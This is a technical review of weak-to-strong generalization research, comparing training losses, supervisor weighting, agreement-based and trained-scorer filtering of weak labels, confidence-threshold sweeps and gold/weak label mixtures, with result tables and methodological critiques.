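Forward KL is large if the student gives almost no probability to an answer that the supervisor gives some probability, so the student has to reproduce all of the supervisor's low-probability guesses. This is useful with a good teacher, because giving "tiger" more probability than "dog" for a picture of a cat conveys real information. But a weak supervisor's low-probability guesses may be mostly noise. Reverse KL lets the student ignore them and concentrate on the answers the supervisor gives high probability.

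With only two possible answers, the effect on training is easy to calculate. If $p$ and $q$ again refer to the supervisor's preferred answer, the gradient is $q-p$ for forward KL, as before, and for reverse KL it is

$$q(1-q)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer.

| Student's probability $q$ | Supervisor's probability $p$ | Forward push | Reverse push |
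|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

For an undecided student, a label with a confidence of 0.99 counts 2.2 times as much as one of 0.72 under forward KL, and 4.9 times as much under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore acts like weighting labels more steeply by confidence. In the last row, the student already has high confidence in a different label from the supervisor's. Forward KL then pushes the student hardest, while reverse KL barely changes it. The smaller update under reverse KL helps if the student is right, but it also means less correction if the student is wrong.

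The steepness also has a drawback. As $p$ approaches 1, the reverse push grows without limit, so an overconfident mistake can outweigh many modest correct labels. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases. Both losses are lowest when $q=p$, so the choice between them matters only if training stops before the student matches its supervisor exactly, or if the student can't match it.

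The main theoretical result covers a student that can't match it. Let $F^\star$ be the true labelling function, $F_w$ the supervisor and $F_{sw}$ the student trained with reverse KL. If the set of functions the student can learn is convex and contains $F^\star$, then

$$\text{KL}(F^\star,F_{sw})\le \text{KL}(F^\star,F_w)-\text{KL}(F_{sw},F_w).$$

The student's loss against the truth is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount of disagreement between student and supervisor. The theorem is meant for a student that keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only its last layer. It assumes that such a student could represent the truth exactly, a strong assumption that Yao and colleagues accept may not hold for real language models. A second theorem relaxes this assumption, but adds error terms that shrink only as the strong ceiling approaches the truth and the number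 of weak labels grows.

They tested the losses on two datasets of preference pairs, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, with 4,000 weak labels each and three random seeds. With students from the GPT-2 family, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset and model pair. With the better Pythia models, of up to a billion parameters, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12, which is close to chance. They suggest that Pythia supervisors may put less noise on the answers they rate lower. But each task had only two answers, so the experiments don't really test the argument about minor guesses.

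Forward KL may also share much of the theoretical advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that, in experiments with small synthetic networks, the student's gain roughly equaled its disagreement with the supervisor under reverse KL, and that forward KL gave almost the same pattern.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, compared a wider family of losses and added more noise to the weak labels in stages. Reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of forward and reverse KL) consistently beat cross-entropy. The Hellinger distance performed best with noise on 10% to 40% of the labels, and at 50%, two others consistently beat cross-entropy. Changing the loss removes the threshold, but the best loss still depends on how noisy the labels are, which a developer without gold labels doesn't know.

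### RAVEN: learning which supervisor to trust

With several supervisors, a developer can also check whether they agree. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to supervisors labelling unfamiliar data, such as a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. Naive training is unreliable in this setting. When a supervisor trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs labelled corrupted ones, the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. Supervisors with similar accuracy on familiar data varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data, so it matters which one the student learns from.

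Their method, RAVEN, gives each supervisor $i$ a weight $\theta_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and trains the student on the weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities. The weights are learned along with the student. The loss can be written as

$$\sum_i\theta_i C_i,\qquad C_i=-\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_k f_i(x)_k\log s(x)_k\Big],$$

where $f_i$ is supervisor $i$ and $s$ is the student. $C_i$ is the cross-entropy between that supervisor's answers and the student's, so lowering the loss moves weight towards the supervisor the student already agrees with. This is circular, and early in training it could lock in whichever supervisor happens to resemble an untrained student. RAVEN therefore starts with a warm-up phase, in which the weights stay equal and the student sees only examples on which all the supervisors agree.

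The main test used three sets of images with a natural shift: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals, and satellite pictures from a different period. Three copies of AlexNet, an old image network, differed only in their random seeds and supervised a much stronger vision model.

| Training method | Mean accuracy | Mean PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, one supervisor | 46.8% | 0.02 |
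| Three supervisors, equal weights | 49.7% | 0.10 |
| Three supervisors, RAVEN | 52.0% | 0.16 |

Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over equal weights, measured as the relative increase in PGR. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and most of the gap to the strong ceiling remains. On ImageNet images with no shift, RAVEN's PGR was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for equal weights and 0.68 for the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which used a single supervisor.

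Results on text varied more. When Llama-3.2-1B models supervised Llama-3.1-8B on product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, PGR was 0.11 with naive training, 0.07 with equal weights and 0.75 with RAVEN. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was only four points, so RAVEN's advantage over naive training was 2.5 points of accuracy. With Qwen2.5-0.5B models supervising Qwen2.5-14B on the same task, RAVEN beat naive training by only 0.4 points. In another test, supervisors trained to judge which answers were helpful had to judge which were harmless. GPT-4o preferred the student's responses after training to its responses before training 64.0% of the time with RAVEN, 62.7% with equal weights and 61.4% with naive training.

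The researchers also applied a consistency filter by training a student only on the images where all three supervisors agreed. Its PGR was 0.111, against 0.104 for a student trained on all the images with equal weights, a difference of about 0.3 points of accuracy. Agreement was more useful as a starting point for learning the weights, where adding the warm-up raised PGR from 0.143 to 0.161.

Learning a separate weight for each supervisor on each image did worse than learning one weight per supervisor, with a PGR of 0.117, even though a supervisor can be good at some images and bad at others. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising so many weights. With one weight per supervisor, RAVEN identified the best of the three supervisors in most runs. It also did slightly better than a student that learned only from the best supervisor, picked using gold labels (0.161 against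 0.150).

### DC-W2S: agreement on steps of reasoning

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to train a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The questions are about biology, such as whether suppressing one gene in a certain cell type changes the activity of another. Experts would have to check millions of steps, so models label them instead.

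The labels come from two kinds of supervisor. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judges each reasoning step under three different prompts. Smaller Qwen3 models continue the reasoning from that step several times and mark the step as correct if about half or more of the attempts reach the right final answer. A majority vote gives the training label. Both kinds of supervisor use the gold final answer, so only the step labels are weak. The student, a 4-billion-parameter reward model, is much smaller than the judge, though replacing the judge with a 4-billion-parameter one made almost no difference to the results.

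Each step gets two scores. The first is the agreement among the supervisors, defined as one minus the variance of their yes-or-no labels. The second is the average agreement on the 20 most similar steps elsewhere in the data. The second score follows the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a student can correct a wrong label if neighbouring steps have correct ones. But it only measures whether the supervisors agree with each other about each neighbour, so it would still be high if they unanimously called half of the neighbours correct and the other half wrong.

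A threshold on each score divides the steps into four groups. To compare them, the researchers trained reward models on different groups and used each model to pick the best of eight attempts at a question. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a type of cell that the reward models had not seen in training.

| Supervisors agree on the step | Supervisors agree on similar steps | F1, this group alone | F1, this group plus the first |
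|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.40 | – |
| Yes | No | 60.56 | 64.16 |
| No | Yes | 57.52 | 64.66 |
| No | No | 52.40 | 64.23 |

Training on all the steps gave 64.01, and a majority vote among the attempts, with no reward model, gave 55.60. Agreement is clearly related to label quality, since the group with both kinds of agreement did best alone and the group with neither did worst. But the first group also contains about 62% of the labels, so part of its lead may come from its size. Training on only that group scored 0.6 points lower than training on everything. Adding back any of the other groups improved the result, even the one with no agreement. Chan and colleagues suggest that some of those steps are difficult rather than wrong.

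They also built a smaller training set of 100,000 chains of reasoning from the original 351,000. They aimed to take a quarter of the steps from each group, so this set deliberately includes doubtful steps. It scored about 64.5 on the unseen cell type, slightly above the full set. When a different model wrote the attempts, the full set scored 70.6, above the 68.4 and 69.7 of two versions of the smaller set. On a new task, linking genetic variants to diseases, the smaller sets scored 88.9 and 89.1, and the full set scored 87.4. The reward model trained on the full set was no better there than taking the model's single most likely answer.

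The groups didn't reliably rank in the same order on the new task. In one version, which used protein sequences to decide which steps were similar, the steps with neither kind of agreement gave an F1 of 89.5 when used alone, and those with both kinds gave 86.1. In another version, which compared genes by how suppressing them changes a cell's appearance, the steps with neither kind gave 85.8 and those with both gave 87.8. A developer would have needed gold labels from the new task to know which steps to keep.

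## How close can filtered weak labels come to gold labels?

The consistency scores in the last section need no gold labels, but most of their gains were small. A developer who has gold labels for a related task can instead train a network to predict when the supervisor is right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this on general knowledge, mathematics and chess. Most students trained on the filtered labels came within about a point of students trained on the same number of gold labels, and a few did better. The exceptions were the larger OLMo2 students on chess, which stayed 12 to 13 points behind.

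### How the scorer works

The scorer, which the paper calls a neural trust function, is a small network of four or eight layers. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer, which reflect the question, any reasoning and the answer. The researchers train the network on the supervisor's answers to gold-labelled questions to predict whether each answer is right. They then score the supervisor's answers on the new task and keep the highest-scoring ones. This adds little computation, since the supervisor already computes the activations when it labels the data.

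A scorer's AUC is the chance that it gives a correct weak label a higher score than a wrong one. On chess, with Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor, the AUC was 0.96. It fell to 0.74 when the scorer used the activations at the end of the question, before the supervisor had written a move. Those activations mostly reflect how hard the question is, so the scorer that reached 0.96 must also be using something about the particular answer.

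The scorer needs a fair number of gold labels. Its AUC was 0.76 with 100 gold-labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured the effect of using fewer gold labels only on the scorers, so it is unclear how much worse a student would do with a scorer trained on fewer.

### What an equal budget leaves out

Within each comparison, every method trains the student on the same number of examples. Naive training here uses a random sample of that many weak labels. The gold baseline uses the same number of gold labels, so it probably sets a lower ceiling than training on every available gold label would.

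Comparing selection rules on sets of equal size is fair, but it doesn't account for the main drawback of filtering, the lost data. As in the earlier worked example, a filtered set can train a better student than a random sample of the same size but a worse one than the whole pool.

The researchers also used gold labels to set the budgets. On general knowledge, the budget was the number of questions in the pool that the supervisor had answered correctly, up to 2,000. If the supervisor got 700 questions right, every method kept 700 labels, and a perfect scorer would have kept exactly the correct ones. On mathematics, the budget was the number of correct answers multiplied by the scorer's estimated purity, and on chess it was always 50,000 puzzles. A developer wouldn't know the first two budgets, but the paper also gives a rule for choosing a threshold from a small gold-labelled sample of the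 target task.

### General knowledge

The scorer was trained on MMLU. The students were trained and tested on five other multiple-choice datasets, four about science (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ) and one about social situations (SocialIQA). The smallest model in each family was the supervisor. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five datasets. The last column covers all eight students, two of which are the same model as their supervisor.

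| How the labels were chosen | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 66.6 |
| Naive (random sample) | 69.3 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 71.8 |
| Supervisor's confidence | 69.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 71.9 |
| Confidence after five example questions | 72.0 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 86.5 | 73.4 |
| Agreement of two supervisors | 70.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 | 72.0 |
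| Public reward model | 68.8 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 86.1 | 71.2 |
| Trained scorer | 73.7 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 74.2 |
| Gold labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 74.3 |

Choosing labels by the supervisor's confidence worked about as well as choosing them at random. With OLMo2-7B as the student, it recovered 47.1% of the gain from gold labels, compared with 48.3% for the random sample and 98.9% for the trained scorer. (These percentages are not PGR.) Confidence became much more useful when the researchers put five example questions with answers before each question. Choosing by confidence then gained an average of 1.5 points over naive training, compared with 2.4 for the scorer.

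However, the scorer's AUC varied oddly between datasets. It was between 0.996 and 1.000 on the two ARC datasets and OpenBookQA, but between 0.69 and 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. Scorers trained and tested on the same dataset averaged only 0.82. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the size of the MMLU training data, about 100,000 questions. Overlap between the training and test questions is a more likely explanation. The training split usually distributed with MMLU is about that size and combines older question sets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used it, the scorer had trained on the gold answers to many of the questions it later filtered.

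The OpenBookQA dataset accounts for about four fifths of the scorer's average advantage over naive training for OLMo2-13B, and about three fifths for OLMo2-7B. Naive training lowered OLMo2-13B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on the scorer's labels raised it to 78.8%.

SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the fairer test. Averaged over those two datasets and all eight students, plain confidence gained 0.3 points over naive training, confidence with five examples gained 1.0, the trained scorer 1.3 and gold labels 1.4. The scorer still came close to gold labels, but gold labels themselves added little, and confidence with five examples achieved most of that gain with far fewer resources.

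### Mathematics

For mathematics, the scorer learned from MATH, a set of competition problems, then selected weak labels for the harder Omni-MATH problems. The students then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that earn a higher reward than the others. The test was AIME, an American mathematics competition.

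| Supervisor and student | No training | Naive | Supervisor's confidence | Confidence the supervisor states in words | Trained scorer | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B supervises 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B supervises 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 4B supervises 8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| 8B supervises 8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

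All of these are Qwen3 models. Training on the labels the scorer kept recovered 89% to 92% of the gain from gold labels, although about three in ten of those labels were wrong. But naive training already recovered 72% to 85%. The researchers weighted the naive training sample by how accurate the model was at each level of difficulty, so the sample wasn't fully random, and the weighting again required gold labels.

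A much larger judge, a 72-billion-parameter reward model built for mathematics, did about as well as the scorer. It raised the 4B student to 23.3, higher than either the scorer or gold labels did. When the 4B model supervised the 8B one, the 8B student reached 27.5 with this judge, just below its result with the scorer. A developer training the strongest model available would not have such a judge.

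Qwen models can also improve under reinforcement learning when the rewards are spurious, so their high scores after naive training may not reflect the quality of the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore tested Llama3.1-8B, from a family less prone to this problem, with Gemma3-1B as its supervisor. They trained the scorer on GSM8K and used it to keep 500 of about 7,500 MATH problems, with a purity of 95%. The untrained student scored 45.8%. Naive training lowered this to 43.0% and plain confidence filtering to 41.3%, while the scorer raised it to 51.1%, recovering 89% of the gain from gold labels, which reached 51.7%. (The paper prints 92.2%, measured from the supervisor's score.) This is the strongest result for the scorer, because the weak labels lowered the student's score until the scorer selected among them.

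### Chess

In the chess experiments, a model reads a written description of the board and must produce the puzzle's listed best move. The puzzles come from the chess site Lichess, and the scorer trained on other puzzles from the same collection.

| How the labels were chosen | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 37.0 | 38.3 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
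| Supervisor's confidence | 39.9 | 40.7 | 23.0 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| Confidence stated in words | 37.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Trained scorer | 41.2 | 41.5 | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Gold labels | 52.9 | 54.5 | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The OLMo2 supervisor was right on 28.5% of test puzzles and the Qwen3 supervisor on 6.9%, so students can become much more accurate than their supervisor even with naive training. Part of what they learn is just how to write down a move.

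Plain confidence did much better here than on general knowledge. It beat naive training for every student in the table except Qwen3-14B. With Qwen3-4B it scored 36.9, against 27.0 for naive training, and also beat both the trained scorer and gold labels. Asking the supervisor to state its confidence was less reliable, and for three of the four Qwen3 students it was worse than choosing at random. So the same signal can be nearly useless on one task and as good as a trained scorer on another, and a developer can't predict which from the method alone.

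Students trained using the scorer beat students trained on gold labels in three of the four Qwen3 columns. But the method doesn't reduce the number of gold labels needed, because the best scorer in the design tests trained on 50,000 gold-labelled puzzles, as many puzzles as each student received. The supervisors also needed 10,000 of their own to learn to write valid moves.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each trained student as the next supervisor, working up from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B. The final student scored 48.2, compared with 44.1 when the smallest model supervised it directly and 46.1 when the 8B model did. Without filtering, the same chain scored 39.1.

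### Why did the filtered students do so well?

To separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of different puzzles, the researchers ran further tests on chess with the Qwen3-0.6B supervisor.

The researchers first tested whether easier puzzles fully explained the filtered set's results. Lichess rates its puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, and the scorer had picked mostly low-rated ones. The researchers therefore drew a random sample with the same mix of ratings, to see if it would work as well as the filtered set. For Qwen3-1.7B it nearly did, scoring 24.8 against the filtered set's 25.4. For Qwen3-4B it scored 29.7, about a third of the way from naive training to the filtered result. For the two larger students, it did worse than naive training.

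The match is imperfect because the ratings reflect what people find hard, which may differ from what a language model finds hard. The supervisor is also probably more accurate on easy puzzles, so the matched sample may have had somewhat cleaner labels than the naive one.

In another control, the researchers kept the scorer's puzzles but replaced every weak label with the gold one. This changes only the 4.7% of labels that are wrong according to the dataset. The table shows results averaged over the four larger Qwen3 students.

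| Puzzles | Labels | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | Weak | 30.2 |
| Random, matched for difficulty | Weak | 30.8 |
| Unselected | Gold | 34.1 |
| Chosen by the scorer | Gold | 35.0 |
| Chosen by the scorer | Weak | 35.7 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the main gains come from data selection, because gold labels on the selected puzzles often beat gold labels on unselected ones, as they did for two of the four students. On average, though, gold labels on unselected puzzles already give most of the improvement over naive training. Selecting the puzzles adds less than a point, and replacing the gold moves with the supervisor's adds less than a point more.

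Differences that small could be noise. The paper's significance tests compare two trained students question by question, so they don't account for how much a student's score would vary between training runs. Qwen3-4B scored 38.7 with 25,000 gold labels but 36.3 with 50,000, a drop of 2.4 points when more labels would be expected to help. The advantage over gold labels is most convincing for Qwen3-14B, where it was 4.2 points.

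The researchers also used Stockfish, a chess engine, to check the "wrong" moves that the scorer had kept. It rated many of them above the listed solution, and 66.1% of the retained moves led to a winning mate. Lichess's notes on the puzzles partly explain this. Its solutions are normally the only good move, but a mate-in-one puzzle can have several correct answers, of which the dataset lists one. The true purity is therefore probably higher than the reported 95%. These alternative mates are only as good as the listed solution, so they can't explain why Stockfish rated some moves above it. Lichess found its solutions with a long Stockfish search, so a shorter search in the follow-up could be responsible.

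This check shows that some apparent errors are harmless, but not that they help the student. The test also marks alternative mates as wrong, so a student gets no credit for learning them.

The last analysis looked at how well the training examples agree about which way to change the student. For each example $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to the student's last-layer activations, and let $V_k$ contain the $k$ directions that account for most of the gradients across the dataset. The share of an example's gradient that lies in those common directions is

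$$\rho_i(k)=\frac{\lVert V_k^{\top} g_i\rVert^2}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

With $k=8$, the scorer's examples had higher shares than those chosen by any other method. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that higher shares make training more stable and efficient. They didn't vary coherence separately from purity and difficulty, so this result is weaker evidence than the other controls. A set of very similar puzzles would also produce coherent gradients, but might teach the student little.

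### Beating gold labels at equal size

A filtered set can beat an equal number of gold labels if its inputs are better suited to the student. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that the choice of inputs can make this difference even when every label is correct. They analysed a linear classifier trained on part of a dataset. If the dataset was small relative to the number of parameters, keeping the easiest examples gave a lower error than keeping a random subset of the same size. If it was large, keeping the hardest was best. Easy examples establish the rough position of the boundary between classes, and hard ones refine it, which only helps once the rough position is established. The same switch from easy to hard examples appeared in an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

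The scorer favors easy examples, so under this theory the advantage over gold labels should be largest when data is scarce. The chess results at different budgets fit this prediction only loosely.

| Training examples | Qwen3-1.7B, filtered | Qwen3-1.7B, gold | Qwen3-4B, filtered | Qwen3-4B, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 30.2 | 28.4 |
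| 25,000 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| 50,000 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |

With 5,000 examples, filtered weak labels gave better results than gold labels for both students. With 10,000 or more, filtered weak labels were better in three of the six comparisons and gold labels in the other three.

None of these experiments trains a student on the full gold-labelled pool. Lichess publishes about 6.06 million puzzles with solutions, roughly 120 times the largest budget, and the Llama student's gold baseline used only 500 of about 7,500 MATH problems. A developer with gold labels could train on the whole pool, including the hard problems that the scorer tends to leave out. Sorscher and colleagues found that hard examples are the most valuable when data is abundant, so the filtered set's advantage could easily disappear.

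The experiments also lack a student trained on all the weak labels, the comparison a developer would most want when deciding whether to filter. DC-W2S did make that comparison, and training on the group of labels with the most agreement gave a slightly lower score on the unseen cell type than training on the full set.

### What happens when the task format changes

The scorer transfers between datasets only if their answers have the same form. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on chess and applied it to the five multiple-choice datasets, its average AUC was 0.56, barely better than chance, compared with 0.92 for the scorer trained on MMLU. Their general-purpose scorer, trained on about a million examples of the supervisor predicting the next token of ordinary text, didn't work reliably either.

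Measuring calibration wouldn't have revealed the failure. The chess-trained scorer had an average calibration error of 0.034 on the multiple-choice questions, about the same as the good scorer's 0.026. A scorer that gives every label the same score, equal to the supervisor's average accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering, because its scores don't separate correct labels from wrong ones. A developer moving to a new kind of task would therefore need some gold labels from that task to check whether the scorer still ranks correct labels above wrong ones.

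*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* skips the weak labels on questions the student can probably answer itself. This raised PGR on SciQ from 0.45 to 0.71 with a Qwen-1.8B supervisor. Transfer also limits this method, because the classifier that picks those questions was trained on ARC and had an AUC of only 0.48 on GSM8K.

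## How does performance change as the threshold rises?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues fixed how many labels each method kept. Raising a threshold, by contrast, usually leaves fewer but more accurate labels, so the student's accuracy tends to rise at first and then fall.

The earlier signal calculation gives an idea of where the trend reverses. Suppose 70% of 10,000 weak labels are correct, the errors are random, and a developer raises the threshold in three steps.

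| Labels kept | Purity | Accuracy of the labels just removed | Usable signal, in gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70% | – | 1,600 |
| 7,000 | 80% | 47% | 2,520 |
| 4,000 | 88% | 69% | 2,310 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 86% | 810 |

The first step removes labels that are worse than a coin toss, so the signal grows. The later steps remove labels that are mostly right. With $m$ labels of purity $p$, the signal is $m(2p-1)^2$, and removing a small group of labels with accuracy $a$ increases it only if

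$$2a-1 < \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1).$$

At a purity of 80%, for example, removing labels improves performance only if they are right less than 65% of the time. This calculation assumes that all questions are equally informative. In practice, a higher threshold also removes hard questions and rare topics, so performance can start to fall at a lower threshold than the calculation predicts.

Purity doesn't always rise with the threshold. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), a classifier selects which model-written solutions to train on. When the researchers filtered by raw probability, purity stayed nearly flat as they excluded more low-scoring solutions. Filtering by the entropy of the classifier's output did raise purity. They attribute the flat result to poor calibration, but filtering on overconfident scores would still raise purity if the scores ranked the solutions correctly,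 so the ranking must have been weak too.

### Four sweeps on mathematics problems

Shi, Cheng and colleagues ran some of the most complete threshold sweeps with strong students in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* The supervisor, a small chat model, answered each question ten times. Its most common final answer became the weak label, and the confidence score was the share of attempts that reached that answer. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B supervised DeepSeek 67B. The pools contained 7,000 questions from GSM8K and 6,000 from the harder MATH dataset.

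| Training labels | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 75.20 | 27.2 | 62.39 | 16.8 |
| Threshold 30% | 79.37 | 27.2 | 68.68 | **21.2** |
| 40% | 79.51 | 29.8 | 70.96 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 30.0 | 69.74 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 31.4 | 70.35 | 15.8 |
| 70% | **80.28** | **34.4** | **71.11** | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 33.2 | 69.14 | 15.0 |
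| 90% | 80.13 | 32.6 | 68.38 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.16 | 22.6 | 67.55 | – |
| Gold labels (strong ceiling) | 80.36 | 33.2 | 75.66 | 19.6 |
| Weak supervisor, for comparison | 74.80 | 23.8 | 48.36 | 11.4 |

With Llama 3 models on GSM8K, accuracy varies by at most 1.3 points, or 17 of the 1,319 test questions, across thresholds from 30% to 90%. The lowest threshold already gains 4.2 points, compared with 5.1 for the best. On MATH, the same models show a clear peak. A threshold of 30% gains nothing, 70% gains 7.2 points, and 100% leaves the student worse than its supervisor.

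A threshold of 70% was best in the other three sweeps, but it is slightly harmful for DeepSeek on MATH, where the student does worse than with naive training from 60% upward. The best threshold here is the lowest one tested, so the true peak may be lower still. The supervisor answers only 11.4% of the test questions correctly and probably seldom repeats an answer, in which case a high threshold would leave very few questions for training.

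Dropping labels may not explain the whole jump from naive training to the first threshold. The filtered sets use the most common of ten answers, but the paper describes naive training as using the supervisor's generated answers and doesn't mention a vote. If the naive student trained on single answers, part of the jump comes from voting, which corrects labels instead of removing them. Training a student on the most common answer to every question would separate the two effects.

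Shi and colleagues found that purity rose steadily with the threshold, so they point to the mix of remaining questions to explain the decline in performance at high thresholds. As the threshold rose, average difficulty on MATH's one-to-five scale fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%, so the filter kept these questions at about 40% of the average rate. The test set, however, still contains hard questions and every topic.

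This explanation is plausible, but the students also trained for fewer steps as the threshold rose. Each student made two passes through its data in batches of 128. The full MATH pool gives about 94 updates, while a filtered set of 1,000 questions would give about 16. The student that scored 22.6 may simply have trained too little. Training a student on an equally small set with the original mix of difficulty and topics would help distinguish the two explanations.

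The same team also tried thresholds of 60% to 90% on PAWS, a paraphrase detection task, and on questions about justice from the ETHICS benchmark, using the supervisor's own probability as the confidence score. Performance barely changed as the threshold rose, staying between 0.5 points below naive training and 1.0 above it. The researchers suspect that raw probabilities are a worse confidence score than agreement between answers. PAWS also had few wrong labels to filter out, since the supervisor was about 90% accurate.

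### When the student also trains on gold labels

Developers often have a few gold labels to mix with the weak ones, and whether a filter helps or hurts can depend on how many they have. Xu, James and Ryu studied such mixtures in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, the medical-imaging paper from the first section, using datasets including PCAM, which consists of small images of lymph-node tissue that may contain cancer. The filter kept a PCAM image if the labelling model gave cancer a probability of at least 0.70 or at most 0.03, which left about half of the images. Filtering slightly hurt the classifier when it had 10 or 20 gold labels but raised its AUC by up to 0.03 when it had 50 or more.

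The table shows the AUC without any filter, averaged over three runs.

| Gold labels | No weak labels | 1,000 weak labels | 5,000 weak labels | 50,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| 500 | 0.922 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.844 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.876 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.874 |

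With 10 gold labels, weak labels help enormously. From 100 upward they do harm, and with 500 or more the harm grows with their number. Xu and colleagues describe this with a formula for the classifier's error, given $n_g$ gold labels and $n_w$ weak ones:

$$R(n_g,n_w)=\frac{\alpha}{(n_g+\lambda n_w)^{\beta}}+\frac{\delta}{(1+\gamma n_g)^{\rho}}+\varepsilon$$

The first term is the error from having too few examples. Both kinds of label reduce it, and $\lambda$ is the value of a weak label relative to a gold one. The second term comes from the labeller's systematic errors, whose size is $\delta$. More weak labels can't reduce this term, but gold labels can. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is unavoidable error. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

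A classifier trained only on gold labels has an error of $\alpha n_g^{-\beta}+\varepsilon$. One trained almost entirely on a very large number of weak labels has an error of about $\delta+\varepsilon$. The two are equal at the crossover,

$$n_g^\star=\left(\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

beyond which weak labels do more harm than good. The crossover was at about 100 gold labels on PCAM, between 20 and 50 on photographs of skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 on chest X-rays.

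A filter increases the first term by reducing $n_w$ and decreases the second by reducing $\delta$. Xu and colleagues argue that the first effect dominates when gold labels are scarce and the second when they are plentiful. This matches the direction of their results, but the formula doesn't really predict it. If the weak pool is large and $\delta$ doesn't depend on $n_g$, adding gold labels shrinks the second term and barely changes the first. Purer weak labels should then help most when gold labels are scarce, but in their results they helped most when gold labels were plentiful.

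The table suggests that a confidence filter may also help by reducing the number of weak labels. Cutting them from 50,000 to 5,000 without selecting for accuracy lowered AUC by 0.009 to 0.016 with 100 or fewer gold labels, but raised it by 0.022 with 500 gold labels and by 0.063 with 5,000. When gold labels are plentiful, any cut in the weak labels helps because it gives the gold labels more influence on training. The filter began to help at a smaller number of gold labels than the unselective cut did, so the accuracy of the remaining weak labels probably matters too, but only a comparison with a random half of the pool would show how much.

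Averaging the filter's effect over different numbers of gold labels hides how the effect varies, and the result depends mostly on which numbers the researchers chose to include. Suppose the filter changes AUC by −0.006 with 10 and 20 gold labels and by +0.01 with 50. The average is almost zero, as if the filter did nothing. Including 500, 1,000 and 5,000 gold labels would make the average positive, which would mislead a developer who has only 10.

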